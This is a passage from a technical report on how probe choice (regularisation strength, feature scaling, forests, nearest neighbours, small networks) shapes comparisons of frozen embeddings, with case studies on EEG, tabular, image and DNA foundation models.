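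Some recent work still uses the same $C$ for every representation without scaling the features. *ISBC* (2026) compares text embeddings with binary codes derived from them, and uses $C = 1$ for binary codes, probabilities, log-odds and raw embeddings. Fixing $C$ avoids the serious mistake of choosing it on the test set. But a probability never exceeds 1, while log-odds can be many times larger, so the penalty can constrain the fit much less when the same code is expressed as log-odds than as probabilities.

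A better method is to choose $C$ separately for each embedding on validation examples kept apart from the training and test sets. An embedding that is $s$ times larger then gets a $C$ that is $s^2$ times smaller. Both embeddings should get the same search, but they need not end up with the same $C$. The search has to be wide, because a tenfold difference in scale changes the best $C$ by a factor of 100. For probes on brain-scan models, *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models* (2026) tried nine values from $10^{-5}$ to $10^3$ and chose the one with the lowest validation log loss. That grid can handle embeddings whose scales differ by a factor of up to about $10^4$, minus the room the search needs around each optimum.

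### What standardising repairs and distorts

The usual alternative is to *standardise* each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Both numbers must come from the training set alone, or information about the test examples leaks into the probe. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) follows the common recipe of standardising the coordinates and then fixing $C$ at 1.

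Standardising removes differences in scale, both between embeddings and between coordinates of one embedding. *RAPTOR* (2026), a method for probing language models, standardises so that a few high-variance coordinates don't dominate the choice of penalty. Standardising can also help the software reach the minimum, since scikit-learn guarantees fast convergence for its sag and saga solvers only when the coordinates have similar scales.

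But standardising does not make a fixed $C$ fair to embeddings of different widths. Copying every coordinate of a 256-dimensional embedding six times gives 1,536 coordinates and no new information. The probe can split each weight into six equal parts, which divides the sum of squared weights by six. Copying therefore has the same effect as multiplying $C$ by six, even if every coordinate is standardised. Real embeddings don't contain exact copies, but wide ones often repeat information across coordinates, so $C$ still needs tuning after standardisation.

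Standardising also discards the relative scales of the coordinates, which may be useful. If an embedding's high-variance coordinates encode the label and the rest contain faint noise, standardising gives the noise the same variance as the signal. For example, it multiplies a coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.01 by 100.

Rotating an embedding does not change the predictions of an L2-penalised probe, because rotating the weights with it preserves their length and therefore the penalty. Shifting the embedding makes no difference either, as long as the intercept is not penalised (scikit-learn's liblinear solver does penalise it). Transforming the embedding by a general invertible matrix $M$ can change the result, because the equivalent weights, $(M^\top)^{-1}w$, usually have a different length and therefore a different penalty. The family of all linear rules thus has the affine invariance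 that Lee and Kondor ask for, but the rule that a penalised fit selects from it does not.

Standardising also removes the invariance to rotation. Suppose an embedding has two uncorrelated coordinates, with standard deviations of 10 and 1, and the label depends on the second. Standardising makes the data equally spread out in both directions. If someone first rotates the embedding by 45 degrees, both new coordinates have a standard deviation of 7.1. Standardising divides both by 7.1, so the data stays ten times more spread out in one direction than in the other. The direction the label depends on now has a standard deviation of 0.14 instead of 1, and the probe needs weights seven times larger to make the same predictions. Under a fixed $C$, the penalty on that direction is about 50 times stronger than without the rotation.

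Two other kinds of scaling avoid this dependence on the axes. Dividing the whole embedding by a single number, such as its overall standard deviation, removes the effect of its units and keeps its shape. *Whitening* rescales the embedding so that its variance is equal in every direction, which makes the penalised fit invariant to all invertible linear maps. But whitening enlarges every low-variance direction, including those that hold only noise, and it needs more examples than dimensions. No choice of scaling is neutral, so *Position* (2026), a paper on evaluating models of heart recordings, uses the validation set to choose whether to standardise, along with the value of $C$ and whether to weight the classes.

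An L1 penalty, which sums the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares, is sensitive to rotation even without standardising. Ng (2004) proved in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* that this can be an advantage. With an L1 penalty, the number of examples needed to learn well grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant coordinates. For any rotation-invariant method, including L2-penalised logistic regression, it grows at least linearly in the worst case. Keeping the label in a few coordinates therefore helps an embedding under an L1 probe but not under an L2 probe.

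### Perfectly separated training data

Turning the penalty off doesn't make the comparison neutral either. Suppose a flat boundary classifies every training example correctly. Doubling the weights and intercept leaves the boundary in place but doubles the log-odds of every true class, so every loss falls. For example, when the log-odds rise from 3 to 6, the loss falls from 0.049 to 0.0025. No finite weights minimise the loss, so an unpenalised probe's weights keep growing until the software stops the fit.

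*RAPTOR* reports that labelled embeddings from language models are often nearly separable in this way, because they have many dimensions and few examples. The length of the weight vector then depends mostly on when the software stopped. Doubling all the coefficients raises the log loss on a held-out example with log-odds of −3 for its true class from 3.05 to 6.00. A few confident mistakes can even make an estimate of usable information negative.

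Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, under gradient descent, the direction of the weights converges to the *maximum-margin* direction, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Convergence is very slow, so huge reductions in the training loss move the boundary only slightly. They also found that further training can help even after the training error reaches zero, and even while the validation loss rises. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as mostly lengthening the weight vector while slowly turning it.

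The held-out score depends on where the boundary ends up. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) notes that when an embedding has more dimensions than there are examples, infinitely many directions can fit the training labels, but only some of them work well on new data. The maximum-margin boundary is a reasonable choice, but it depends on distances, so stretching one coordinate changes which boundary has the widest margin. An unpenalised probe on separated data is therefore still not invariant to general linear maps.

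Width alone can make the training data separable. In 1965 Thomas Cover counted how many ways of assigning two labels to $n$ points in $d$ dimensions allow a flat boundary to separate them perfectly. For a boundary with an intercept, the number is

$$S(n, d) = 2 \sum_{k=0}^{d} \binom{n-1}{k}$$

out of $2^n$ possible labellings. The formula requires the points to be in *general position*, which in two dimensions means that no three lie on a line. For the four corners of a square it gives $2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14$ of the 16 labellings. The two that fail are the exclusive-or pattern and the same pattern with its colours swapped.

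With 1,000 training examples, the formula gives very different results for two common widths:

| Dimensions | Share of all labellings that a flat boundary separates |
|---|---|
| 256 | about 1 in $10^{55}$ |
| 1,536 | all of them |

In 1,536 dimensions, $d$ is larger than $n - 1$, so the sum includes every term and a probe can reach 100% training accuracy even on random labels. In 256 dimensions, a probe would practically never fit random labels perfectly, though it could still get well over half of them right. A higher training accuracy for the wider embedding may therefore reflect only its width. Half of all labellings are separable when $n = 2(d+1)$, which is 514 examples in 256 dimensions and 3,074 in 1,536. Real embeddings may lie in a subspace with fewer dimensions, in which case $d$ in the formula is that smaller number.

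### Unconverged fits and rare classes

The software may stop before it reaches the lowest loss. scikit-learn allows 100 iterations by default, while the papers above use limits between 1,000 and 20,000. A fit that used every allowed iteration probably stopped early, and the fitted object's `n_iter_` attribute records how many it used. When a researcher trains the probe by gradient descent for a set number of passes through the data (epochs), validation performance that is best at the last epoch is a sign that training stopped early. Johny and Sankoorikal found this in 58 of 90 fits on BIOT with a ten-epoch recipe.

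An unconverged fit can favour one embedding, because an embedding's scale affects how fast the probe trains as well as how strongly the penalty affects it. When the coordinates are small, the probe needs large weights but has small gradients. At a fixed learning rate, it may be far from converged when a probe on an embedding with larger coordinates has finished. Refitting with a stricter tolerance is a simple check, since a converged probe's score should hardly change.

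Rare classes need a different check, which is to compare AUROC with *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracies on each class. In one test set that Johny and Sankoorikal used, only 252 of 16,964 windows (1.485%) counted as seizures, so a probe that always predicts "no seizure" would have an accuracy of 98.5% but a balanced accuracy of 50%. A high AUROC with a balanced accuracy near 50% is the warning sign. For one version of BIOT, the AUROC was 87.4 on a scale of 0 to 100 and the balanced accuracy was 50.1. The probe mostly ranked seizures above other windows, but it put almost every window on the same side of the 0.5 threshold.

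Researchers can move the threshold using validation data or weight the classes during fitting. scikit-learn's "balanced" option multiplies the loss of each example in class $k$ by $n/(Kn_k)$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, $K$ is the number of classes, and $n_k$ is the number of training examples in class $k$. The training set for that seizure task had 1,894 positives among 286,964 windows, so each positive would get a weight of 75.8 and each negative a weight of 0.50. Probabilities from the weighted fit no longer match the true class frequencies, so they are unsuitable for an ordinary log-loss comparison.

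### Matched probes on CHB-MIT

Johny and Sankoorikal's study shows how much these choices can matter. They re-examined a 2026 paper by Dani and Liebe, who adapted the last block of BIOT and of CBraMod to new recordings without using labels. Dani and Liebe then trained probes on the frozen embeddings to detect seizures in CHB-MIT, a public EEG dataset, and reported that adaptation raised AUROC by 36.2 points for BIOT and 29.5 for CBraMod.

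Most of this gain came from differences other than $C$. By default, the released code probed a pretrained network for the baseline but started adaptation from a randomly initialised one. For CBraMod, the probe also read a layer meant for reconstructing the input, with *dropout*, which randomly switches off units during training, still active. When Johny and Sankoorikal used pretrained weights in both cases, the CBraMod gain was still 8.7 points. Reading the encoder's output with dropout off reduced it to 0.01 (95% interval −0.02 to +0.04). The corrected BIOT gain was −0.6 (−3.8 to +2.6).

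They then tested the models on five groupings of the patients in CHB-MIT and in a second collection, Siena. Their fixed recipe trained every linear probe for ten epochs at one learning rate, and BIOT again seemed to gain from adaptation. For the tuned probes, they tried 30 combinations of learning rate and weight penalty on every embedding, with up to 500 epochs, and chose among them by validation AUROC. The BIOT embeddings were the same in both columns, without standardisation:

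| Recordings | Gain with fixed recipe | Gain with tuned probe |
|---|---|---|
| CHB-MIT, patient groups | +1.9 | −0.5 |
| Siena, patient groups | +9.2 | +1.7 |
| Siena, filtered signal | +4.1 | −0.1 |
| CHB-MIT, original split, rescaled input | +8.8 | +0.6 |

The fixed recipe had trained both probes badly. On Siena, the unadapted BIOT embedding scored 51.3, barely above chance, and tuning raised it to 73.6. In the last row, both embeddings had scored below 42, worse than guessing, and rose above 72 after tuning. Standardising the coordinates but keeping the ten-epoch recipe also reduced the Siena gain, from 9.2 to 1.7 points.

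To rule out poor optimisation as an explanation, Johny and Sankoorikal also fitted L2-penalised logistic regression in two of the BIOT settings, on both raw and standardised coordinates. They chose $C$ from seven values between $10^{-4}$ and $10^2$ by validation AUROC. All 840 fits converged, and none of the eight comparisons demonstrated an improvement from adaptation. In five, the difference was equivalent to zero within three points. The other three, all on Siena, were inconclusive, and one interval extended to +10.8.

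In 45 of the 120 selected fits, $C$ was at the edge of the grid, and in 39 of those it was at the strongest penalty. A still stronger penalty might have improved those 39 probes, but the researchers didn't extend the grid to test this. Convergence doesn't rule it out, because it only means that the software found the best weights for the $C$ it was given. When many selections fall at an edge, it's worth widening the search for both embeddings.

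The fitting method also changed the comparison between pretrained and untrained BIOT. On the original CHB-MIT split, the untrained network always scored higher, but its lead depended on the probe:

| Probe | Pretrained | Untrained | Lead of untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw coordinates, ten epochs | 55.0 | 90.1 | 35.1 |
| Standardised coordinates, ten epochs | 79.1 | 88.4 | 9.3 |
| Logistic regression | 84.0 | 89.1 | 5.1 |

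This split has only two test patients, so it is weak evidence about the networks themselves. Across all the settings, tuning reversed the order of pretrained and untrained BIOT in 7 of 16 comparisons. In six of those seven, the two differed by 2.2 points or less before tuning. For CBraMod, the order stayed the same in all 16.

### A sweep of C on TabPFNv2

A large enough difference between embeddings can persist under almost any reasonable penalty. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) probed TabPFNv2, a network that reads a table of labelled rows and predicts the labels of new ones. With $C = 1$, the average accuracy of a linear probe over 49 datasets rose from 0.47 at layer 8 to 0.78 at layer 9. They concluded that the classes become linearly readable at that point.

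They then repeated the fits with five values of $C$, on 45 datasets with five random seeds, for the input and all 12 layers (numbered from 0). The embeddings stayed the same throughout. The average accuracies for the last four layers were:

| Layer | $C=0.01$ | $C=0.1$ | $C=1$ | $C=10$ | $C=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.483 | 0.481 | 0.480 | 0.477 | 0.460 |
| 9 | **0.804** | 0.778 | 0.771 | 0.773 | 0.772 |
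| 10 | 0.802 | **0.795** | **0.790** | **0.788** | **0.784** |
| 11 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.623 | 0.623 | 0.609 |

The jump in accuracy from layer 8 to layer 9 was between 0.29 and 0.32 at every $C$. Within either layer, varying $C$ by a factor of 10,000 changed accuracy by at most 0.033, so the penalty can't explain the jump.

Biloš and colleagues concluded that they could report $C = 1$ without loss of generality. That is reasonable for the jump, but the order of layers 9 and 10 depends on $C$. Layer 10 leads by 0.019 at $C = 1$, while layer 9 leads by 0.002 at $C = 0.01$, where both layers score highest. If $C$ were tuned for each layer, the two would be practically tied.

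## What random forests, nearest neighbours and small networks reward

Logistic regression produces flat boundaries at any value of $C$, while random forests, nearest neighbours and small neural networks can produce nonlinear boundaries of different shapes. These three probes also differ in which transformations of an embedding leave their predictions unchanged, so a transformation that has no effect on one probe can greatly lower another's score.

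### How a tree chooses its cuts

A decision tree passes each example through a series of yes-or-no tests that each compare one coordinate with a threshold. Biau and Scornet (2015), in *A Random Forest Guided Tour*, describe the standard way to choose these tests. The algorithm starts with all the training examples in one cell and measures how mixed their labels are. With two classes, the usual measure is the *Gini impurity*, $2p_0p_1$, where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the classes' shares of the cell. It is 0.5 for an even mixture and 0 for a cell containing only one class.

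The algorithm then tries a cut between every two neighbouring values of every coordinate. It keeps the cut that gives the two new cells the lowest average impurity, weighted by the number of examples in each. For example, a cell with four red and four blue points has an impurity of 0.5. A cut that puts four reds and one blue on one side and three blues on the other gives impurities of 0.32 and 0, for a weighted average of 0.20. The algorithm places the threshold halfway between the two values on either side of the cut, then repeats the search in each new cell.

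A *random forest* grows many trees and combines their votes. Each tree gets its own random sample of the training examples, usually drawn with replacement. At each cut the algorithm considers only a random subset of the coordinates, typically about $\sqrt{d}$ out of $d$ for classification. scikit-learn grows 100 trees by default. *Random Forests*, a chapter of the textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, explains the randomness with a formula for the variance of an average of $B$ trees:

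$$\rho\sigma^2 + \frac{1-\rho}{B}\sigma^2$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one tree's prediction over different training sets, and $\rho$ is the correlation between two trees' predictions. Adding trees shrinks only the second term. Restricting which coordinates each cut can use makes the trees less alike, which lowers $\rho$ and shrinks the first term.

In a random forest, only the order of the values along a coordinate affects how a cut groups the training examples. Multiplying a coordinate by 1,000, taking its logarithm or standardising it doesn't change the groups, so the problems of scale that affect a penalised linear probe hardly arise. A nonlinear rescaling can still change how a few new examples are classified, which Galili and Meilijson (2016), in *Splitting matters*, traced to placing the threshold midway between the training values on either side of a cut. If those values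 are 2 and 10, the threshold is 6. If someone squares the coordinate first, the threshold is 52, which corresponds to 7.2 on the original scale, so a new example at 7 changes sides. The effect is small when a cut rests on many examples. In their simplest setting, a midpoint threshold misclassified about 4% of new points after training on 10 examples and 0.4% after 100, which leaves few errors that a rescaling could correct.

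### Diagonal boundaries

Trees are much more sensitive to rotation. In a version of Rosenberg's square with sides of length one and no label noise, suppose a point is red if its second coordinate is larger than its first. One linear rule, $z_2 - z_1 > 0$, classifies every point correctly.

A tree has to follow the diagonal with a staircase. With $L$ final cells (*leaves*), the best it can do is to divide the square into $L/2$ vertical strips and cut each strip horizontally at the height where the diagonal crosses its middle. Two small triangles in each strip end up with the wrong colour. Each has two sides of length $1/L$ and so an area of $1/(2L^2)$, and there are $L$ triangles, so

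$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{2L}$$

A tree of depth three has eight leaves and misclassifies 6.25% of the points. Rosenberg's label noise raises this to the 15% quoted earlier. Reducing the error to 1% takes 50 leaves, and each leaf needs enough training examples to place its edges correctly.

Now rotate the embedding by 45 degrees, so that its coordinates become

$$u = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt{2}}$$

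A point is red when $v > 0$. A single cut classifies everything correctly, and the tree is as good as the linear probe.

This is enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose a rival embedding has its boundary parallel to an axis, but 3% of its points are on the wrong side and no probe can identify them. The linear probe scores 100% on the diagonal embedding and 97% on the rival, while the best depth-three tree scores 93.75% on the diagonal embedding and 97% on the rival. After the rotation, both probes rank the originally diagonal embedding higher.

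A forest reduces the problem because averaging many slightly different staircase boundaries gives a smoother one, but *Random Forests* shows that the resulting regions still look axis-oriented. Researchers have also built *oblique* forests, which split on combinations of coordinates. *Jacobian Aligned Random Forests* (2025) reviews several and notes that those using random combinations often need more trees because their directions may not line up with the label. One method, described in *Sparse Projection Oblique Randomer Forests* (2015), randomly rotates the data before growing each tree. If every rotation is equally likely, the orientation of the embedding no longer matters on average. But the forest then becomes sensitive to scale, because a rotation mixes coordinates that may have very different variances.

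The best evidence that orientation matters on real data comes from tables, not embeddings. In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) compared tree-based models with neural networks, tuning each with about 400 rounds of random search. The trees did better on the original columns, but the networks overtook them when the researchers randomly rotated 15 classification datasets with numerical columns. They attribute the reversal to rotation mixing columns that are meaningful on their own, such as age and weight, with columns that have little to do with the label.

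The individual coordinates of an embedding may not mean anything on their own. Lee and Kondor show that a language model's outputs do not determine the coordinate system of its last layer. If one embedding has the label along an axis and another has it along a diagonal, a forest will make the first look more separable for a reason that may not interest the researcher. Refitting the forest on a few random rotations of both embeddings would show how much of the gap depends on the choice of coordinates.

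### When few coordinates carry the label

Trying only about $\sqrt{d}$ coordinates at each cut is a gamble if most coordinates are useless. If $r$ of the $d$ coordinates are relevant and the forest tries $m$ of them, the chance that at least one relevant coordinate is available is

$$1 - \binom{d-r}{m} \Big/ \binom{d}{m}$$

*Random Forests* gives this chance for two relevant coordinates and a growing number of irrelevant ones. The last row below applies the same formula to a 768-coordinate embedding, a common width:

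| Irrelevant coordinates | Coordinates tried per cut | Chance that a relevant one is available |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.52 |
| 25 | 5 | 0.34 |
| 50 | 7 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.19 |
| 150 | 12 | 0.15 |
| 766 | 27 | 0.07 |

In the last case, 93% of the cuts near the top of the trees would divide the examples on noise. The chapter compared forests with gradient boosting, which grows trees one after another to correct the remaining errors. In this comparison, boosting considered every coordinate at each cut. With 300 training examples, the forest fell further behind boosting as the chance in the third column shrank.

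The number of relevant coordinates matters more than the number of irrelevant ones. With six relevant coordinates among 106, the chance that a split can use at least one of them is 46%, and the forest did about as well against boosting as it would have without the noise. If a tenth of a 768-coordinate embedding is relevant, the chance is about 95%. A forest therefore penalises an embedding that keeps the label in one or two coordinates, unless the researcher raises $m$, the number of coordinates sampled at each split. The textbook advises tuning $m$.

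A tree that considers every coordinate rewards the opposite. Ng proved his lower bound for rotation-invariant methods using a problem where the label depends only on whether the first coordinate exceeds a threshold, which a tree can solve with one split. In a similar experiment with noisier labels and 100 training examples, the error of L2-penalised logistic regression approached 50% as he added irrelevant coordinates to bring the total to 1,000.

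But searching every coordinate is risky when examples are scarce, because some useless coordinate will often separate them by luck. Hackett, Thudumu and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Objective Matters in Extreme Low-Data FGVC*, graded the clarity of emeralds in 37 photographs using four frozen image networks of the same design. They trained each probe on 36 photographs, tested it on the remaining one and repeated this for all 37. As a control, they also probed vectors of random numbers. The scores are AUROC, averaged over the three grades:

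| Embedding | Logistic regression | Random forest | XGBoost (boosted trees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised network | **0.768** | **0.713** | 0.604 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.735 | 0.596 | 0.706 |
| MAE | 0.636 | 0.603 | **0.713** |
| DINOv3 | 0.625 | 0.497 | 0.470 |
| Random numbers | 0.474 | 0.403 | 0.689 |

MAE, which was trained to fill in hidden parts of images, moves from third place to first under boosted trees. Hackett and colleagues suggest that it holds information about the grades that classifiers with flat boundaries can't use. They may be right, but the random numbers contain no information about emeralds and still beat the supervised network by 0.085. A reversal of this size on 37 images could easily be luck.

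### Votes among nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour probe has nothing to fit. The researcher stores the labelled embeddings, and the probe gives each new example the most common label among the $k$ closest ones. With labels coded as 0 and 1, the share of votes for class 1 is

$$\hat{y}(q) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}(q)|} \sum_{n \in \mathcal{N}(q)} y_n$$

where $\mathcal{N}(q)$ is the set of neighbours of the new example $q$. In practice, many researchers first rescale every embedding to length one and measure closeness by *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) includes such a test, in which 50 neighbours vote with weights that depend on similarity and a *temperature* of 0.1. With the usual exponential weights, a neighbour with a similarity of 0.9 counts 2.7 times as much as one with 0.8.

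Rotating or shifting an embedding leaves all Euclidean distances the same. Multiplying every coordinate by one number changes the distances but not their order, so the neighbours stay the same too. (Cosine similarity also survives rotation and overall scaling, but not shifts, because they move the origin from which it measures angles.)

Stretching some coordinates more than others can change a nearest-neighbour prediction. Suppose a new example is at (0, 0), with a red neighbour at (1, 0) and a blue one at (0, 2). The red one is closer, but multiplying the first coordinate by three moves it to (3, 0), which makes the blue one closer. A linear probe could undo the stretch by dividing one weight by three, but a nearest-neighbour probe has no weights to adjust. It works well when the directions with the most variance also distinguish the classes.

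An embedding that scores well with a linear probe can still group poorly by distance. *K-CLUE* (2026) sorts cells in microscope images by whether they carry Ki67, a marker of cell division. It groups the embeddings by distance without using labels, so it depends on variance as a neighbour vote does. Across the image networks it tested, grouping quality had a rank correlation of −0.54 with the AUROC of a linear probe. The two networks with the highest probe scores, 0.9964 and 0.9957, were among the three worst for grouping. Whitening the embeddings first brought the groupings to within 0.9 points of the linear probe on average. The negative correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the top probe scores are so close to the maximum that their order means little.

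*All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that a few "rogue" dimensions dominate cosine similarity in the embeddings of transformer language models, which can obscure the information in the other dimensions. Standardising the dimensions improved the match with human judgements of word similarity in every model tested.

Equalising the variance doesn't always help, though. *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (2026) compared simple classifiers on text embeddings with few labels, including nearest centroid, which picks the class whose average embedding is closest, and shrinkage LDA, which first evens out the spread within the classes. LDA beat nearest centroid in all 16 settings on E5-Mistral embeddings, by 7.1 points on average, but lost to it in all 16 on BGE-large embeddings. A distance-based probe would therefore understate E5-Mistral relative to BGE-large, and adding the correction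 would shift the comparison in E5-Mistral's favour.

*LeJEPA* (2025) proves that, among embeddings with the same total variance, a normal distribution with equal variance in all directions gives a nearest-neighbour probe the smallest bias. The argument concerns embeddings meant for tasks not yet specified. For one known label, an embedding with more variance along the direction that separates its classes can do better.

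### How a small network bends the space

A small neural network first computes new coordinates from the embedding and then applies a linear probe to them. With one hidden layer of the common ReLU type, the new coordinates are

$$h_j = \max(0,\; w_j \cdot z + b_j)$$

Each hidden unit $j$ is zero on one side of a flat boundary and rises steadily on the other. Two such units, $h_1 = \max(0, z_1 + z_2)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, -z_1 - z_2)$, are enough for the exclusive-or pattern. Their sum is 2 at the red clusters, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and 0 at the blue ones, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so the rule $h_1 + h_2 > 1$ separates the two colours.

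Training finds some boundaries more easily than others. Grinsztajn and colleagues smoothed the labels in their training sets, which removed fine, irregular patterns. The trees became much less accurate, but the networks' accuracy barely changed, which suggests that the networks had not been learning those patterns. Useless columns also reduced the networks' performance more than the trees'. *TabPFN* (2022), which introduced the predecessor of TabPFNv2, reports the same contrast. Adding noise columns made a small network perform worse, while the performance of boosted trees stayed about the same.

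The effect of rotating an embedding depends on how the researcher trains the network. *On the non-universality of deep learning* (2022) states that rotation leaves the distribution of predictions unchanged if the starting weights are independent draws from one normal distribution and training uses plain gradient descent. Any single run may still differ, because its random starting weights point in different directions relative to the data. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (2020) points out that Adam and AdaGrad, two popular training methods that adjust each weight's step size separately, lack this invariance to rotation. With them, only reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs is sure to make no difference.

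The same network architecture also isn't an equally flexible probe on embeddings of different widths. A first hidden layer of 256 units has 65,536 weights on an embedding with 256 coordinates and 491,520 on one with 1,920.

The table shows which changes leave each probe's predictions the same. For forests and networks, "yes" means the same on average over random seeds:

| Change to the embedding | Logistic regression, fixed $C$ | Random forest | Nearest neighbours, Euclidean | Small network |
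|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the coordinates | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Add a constant to each coordinate | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Multiply everything by one number | no | yes | yes | no |
| Stretch coordinates unequally | no | yes | no | no |
| Apply an increasing curve to each coordinate | no | nearly | no | no |
| Rotate | yes | no | yes | only with plain gradient descent |

Standardising first would change the second, third and fourth rows to "yes" for every probe, but no probe would then be invariant to rotation.

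### Five DNA models and 57 datasets

The largest test of these differences on frozen embeddings in this report comes from genetics. In *What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition*, Civale, Bagdanov and Magi (2026) asked whether networks pretrained on DNA offer anything that simple counting does not. They tested five models on 57 classification datasets, with tasks such as recognising promoters (where the reading of a gene starts) and splice sites (where cells cut and rejoin a gene's transcript). For each sequence, they averaged the model's final-layer vectors into one embedding.

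Their baseline was a list of *k-mer* frequencies, which record how often each string of $k$ DNA letters occurs. There are $4^6 = 4{,}096$ possible 6-mers. They scored every probe by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for chance. For two classes it is

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

where $TP$ and $TN$ count the correct positive and negative predictions, and $FP$ and $FN$ the wrong ones.

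With a random forest, 6-mer counts beat HyenaDNA on 40 of the 57 datasets, DNABERT-2 on 44 and Evo2 on 52. They beat Caduceus on 26 and NTv3 on only 13. To see whether this depended on the forest, Civale and colleagues repeated the comparison with L2-penalised logistic regression and with a network of two hidden layers. Each figure is the embedding's mean MCC minus that of the 6-mer counts under the same probe:

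| Model | Coordinates | Random forest | Logistic regression | Small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTv3 | 1,536 | +0.061 | +0.096 | +0.069 |
| Caduceus | 256 | −0.006 | +0.012 | +0.003 |
| HyenaDNA | 256 | −0.052 | −0.009 | −0.016 |
| DNABERT-2 | 768 | −0.088 | −0.078 | −0.089 |
| Evo2 | 1,920 | −0.222 | −0.260 | −0.260 |

The order of the five models is the same in all three columns. Only Caduceus changes sign, going from just below the counting baseline to just above it. Whether it beats counting therefore depends on whether the probe is the forest or one of the other two, but the margins are so small that "about equal" is the better description under all three.

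Four of the five embeddings improve relative to the 6-mer counts when logistic regression replaces the random forest, so in this table the forest, if anything, favours the counts. That would make sense, since each count has its own meaning and trees split on one coordinate at a time. Civale and colleagues argue against a forest bias towards sparse counts because NTv3's lead is larger under the linear probe. The larger lead does show that NTv3's win doesn't depend on the forest, but it doesn't rule out such a bias.

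Another comparison in the same paper gives a different picture. There, Civale and colleagues measured how each embedding's mean MCC changed when they replaced the forest with a linear probe. DNABERT-2 lost 0.041 and HyenaDNA lost 0.036, while Caduceus gained 0.023. All three changes were statistically significant. The changes for NTv3 (+0.009) and Evo2 (−0.027) were not, and the k-mer baseline hardly moved (−0.004). Subtracting the baseline's change makes the two comparisons easier to set side by side:

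| Model | Change from forest to linear, relative to best k-mers | Same change in the three-probe table, relative to 6-mers |
|---|---|---|
| NTv3 | +0.013 | +0.035 |
| Caduceus | +0.027 | +0.018 |
| HyenaDNA | −0.032 | +0.043 |
| DNABERT-2 | −0.037 | +0.010 |
| Evo2 | −0.023 | −0.038 |

The direction is reversed for HyenaDNA and DNABERT-2. One would conclude from the first column that HyenaDNA's embedding needs a nonlinear probe, but from the second that a linear probe suits it better than a forest.

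The columns differ in both baseline and pipeline. The first uses the best of 4-mers, 5-mers and 6-mers as its baseline, chosen for each dataset after seeing the results, while the second always uses 6-mers. The three-probe experiment used cross-validation and scaled the coordinates on the training data, whereas the first column comes from an earlier set of runs. Unscaled coordinates could have lowered the linear probe's scores on some embeddings, as they did for BIOT, but the paper does not measure the effect of each difference separately. Its dataset-by-dataset scores for HyenaDNA and Caduceus also conflict with its win counts, which is another reason to treat the figures for these two models with caution.

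The method of reducing each sequence to a single vector also affected the scores. Using DNABERT-2's special summary token instead of the average raised its mean MCC from 0.428 to 0.463, though on slightly fewer datasets. Taking the maximum of each coordinate instead of the average raised Evo2's mean MCC from 0.245 to 0.295. These gains are about as large as most of the changes between probes.

Civale and colleagues then joined each embedding to the 6-mer counts and trained a forest on both together. NTv3 improved the score on 46 datasets, by 0.072 on average over all 57, and Caduceus added 0.022. The other three embeddings lowered it:

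| Embedding added to the 4,096 counts | Coordinates added | Mean change in MCC |
|---|---|---|
| HyenaDNA | 256 | −0.016 |
| DNABERT-2 | 768 | −0.034 |
| Evo2 | 1,920 | −0.075 |

Adding coordinates can't remove information, so these losses come from the probe. The forest tries about 64 coordinates per cut on the counts alone. With Evo2 added, it tries about 77, of which only about 52 on average are counts. The other 25 or so are embedding coordinates, which make the forest more likely to cut on noise. The losses grow with the number of added coordinates, which fits this explanation. But the embeddings with more coordinates are also the weaker ones, so they may simply have misled the forest more.

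In a final experiment, Civale and colleagues used a linear probe to test whether the embeddings reflect the order of the DNA letters, which 6-mer counts mostly ignore. They shuffled each sequence without changing any of its 6-mer counts, then retrained the probe on the shuffled sequences. The mean MCC fell by 0.079 for NTv3, 0.030 for HyenaDNA and 0.013 for DNABERT-2. HyenaDNA's embedding therefore contains useful information about order that the counts lack, even though adding the embedding to the counts made the forest worse.

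## How classifiers draw boundaries in hyperbolic space

The probes described so far treat an embedding as a point in ordinary flat space. Some models instead place their inputs in *hyperbolic space*, which has constant negative curvature and where volume grows exponentially with distance from any point. Researchers have adapted logistic regression and random forests to hyperbolic space, so anyone who probes such an embedding also has to choose between flat ("Euclidean") and hyperbolic probes, which is to a surprising extent a choice of coordinates.

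### Why trees fit

A tree in which every node has two children has $2^h$ nodes at depth $h$. Suppose we want to draw the tree so that each node's distance from the root is proportional to its depth and no two nodes are closer than some fixed distance. As Alvarado (2026) explains in *What Survives Composition?*, a flat space of $d$ dimensions only has room for a number of nodes proportional to $h^d$, so a deep tree soon runs out of room. In hyperbolic space, the room grows exponentially with distance from the root, as the number of nodes does. A circle of radius 10 in the hyperbolic plane has a circumference of $2\pi \sinh 10$, or about 69,000, compared with 63 in the flat plane.

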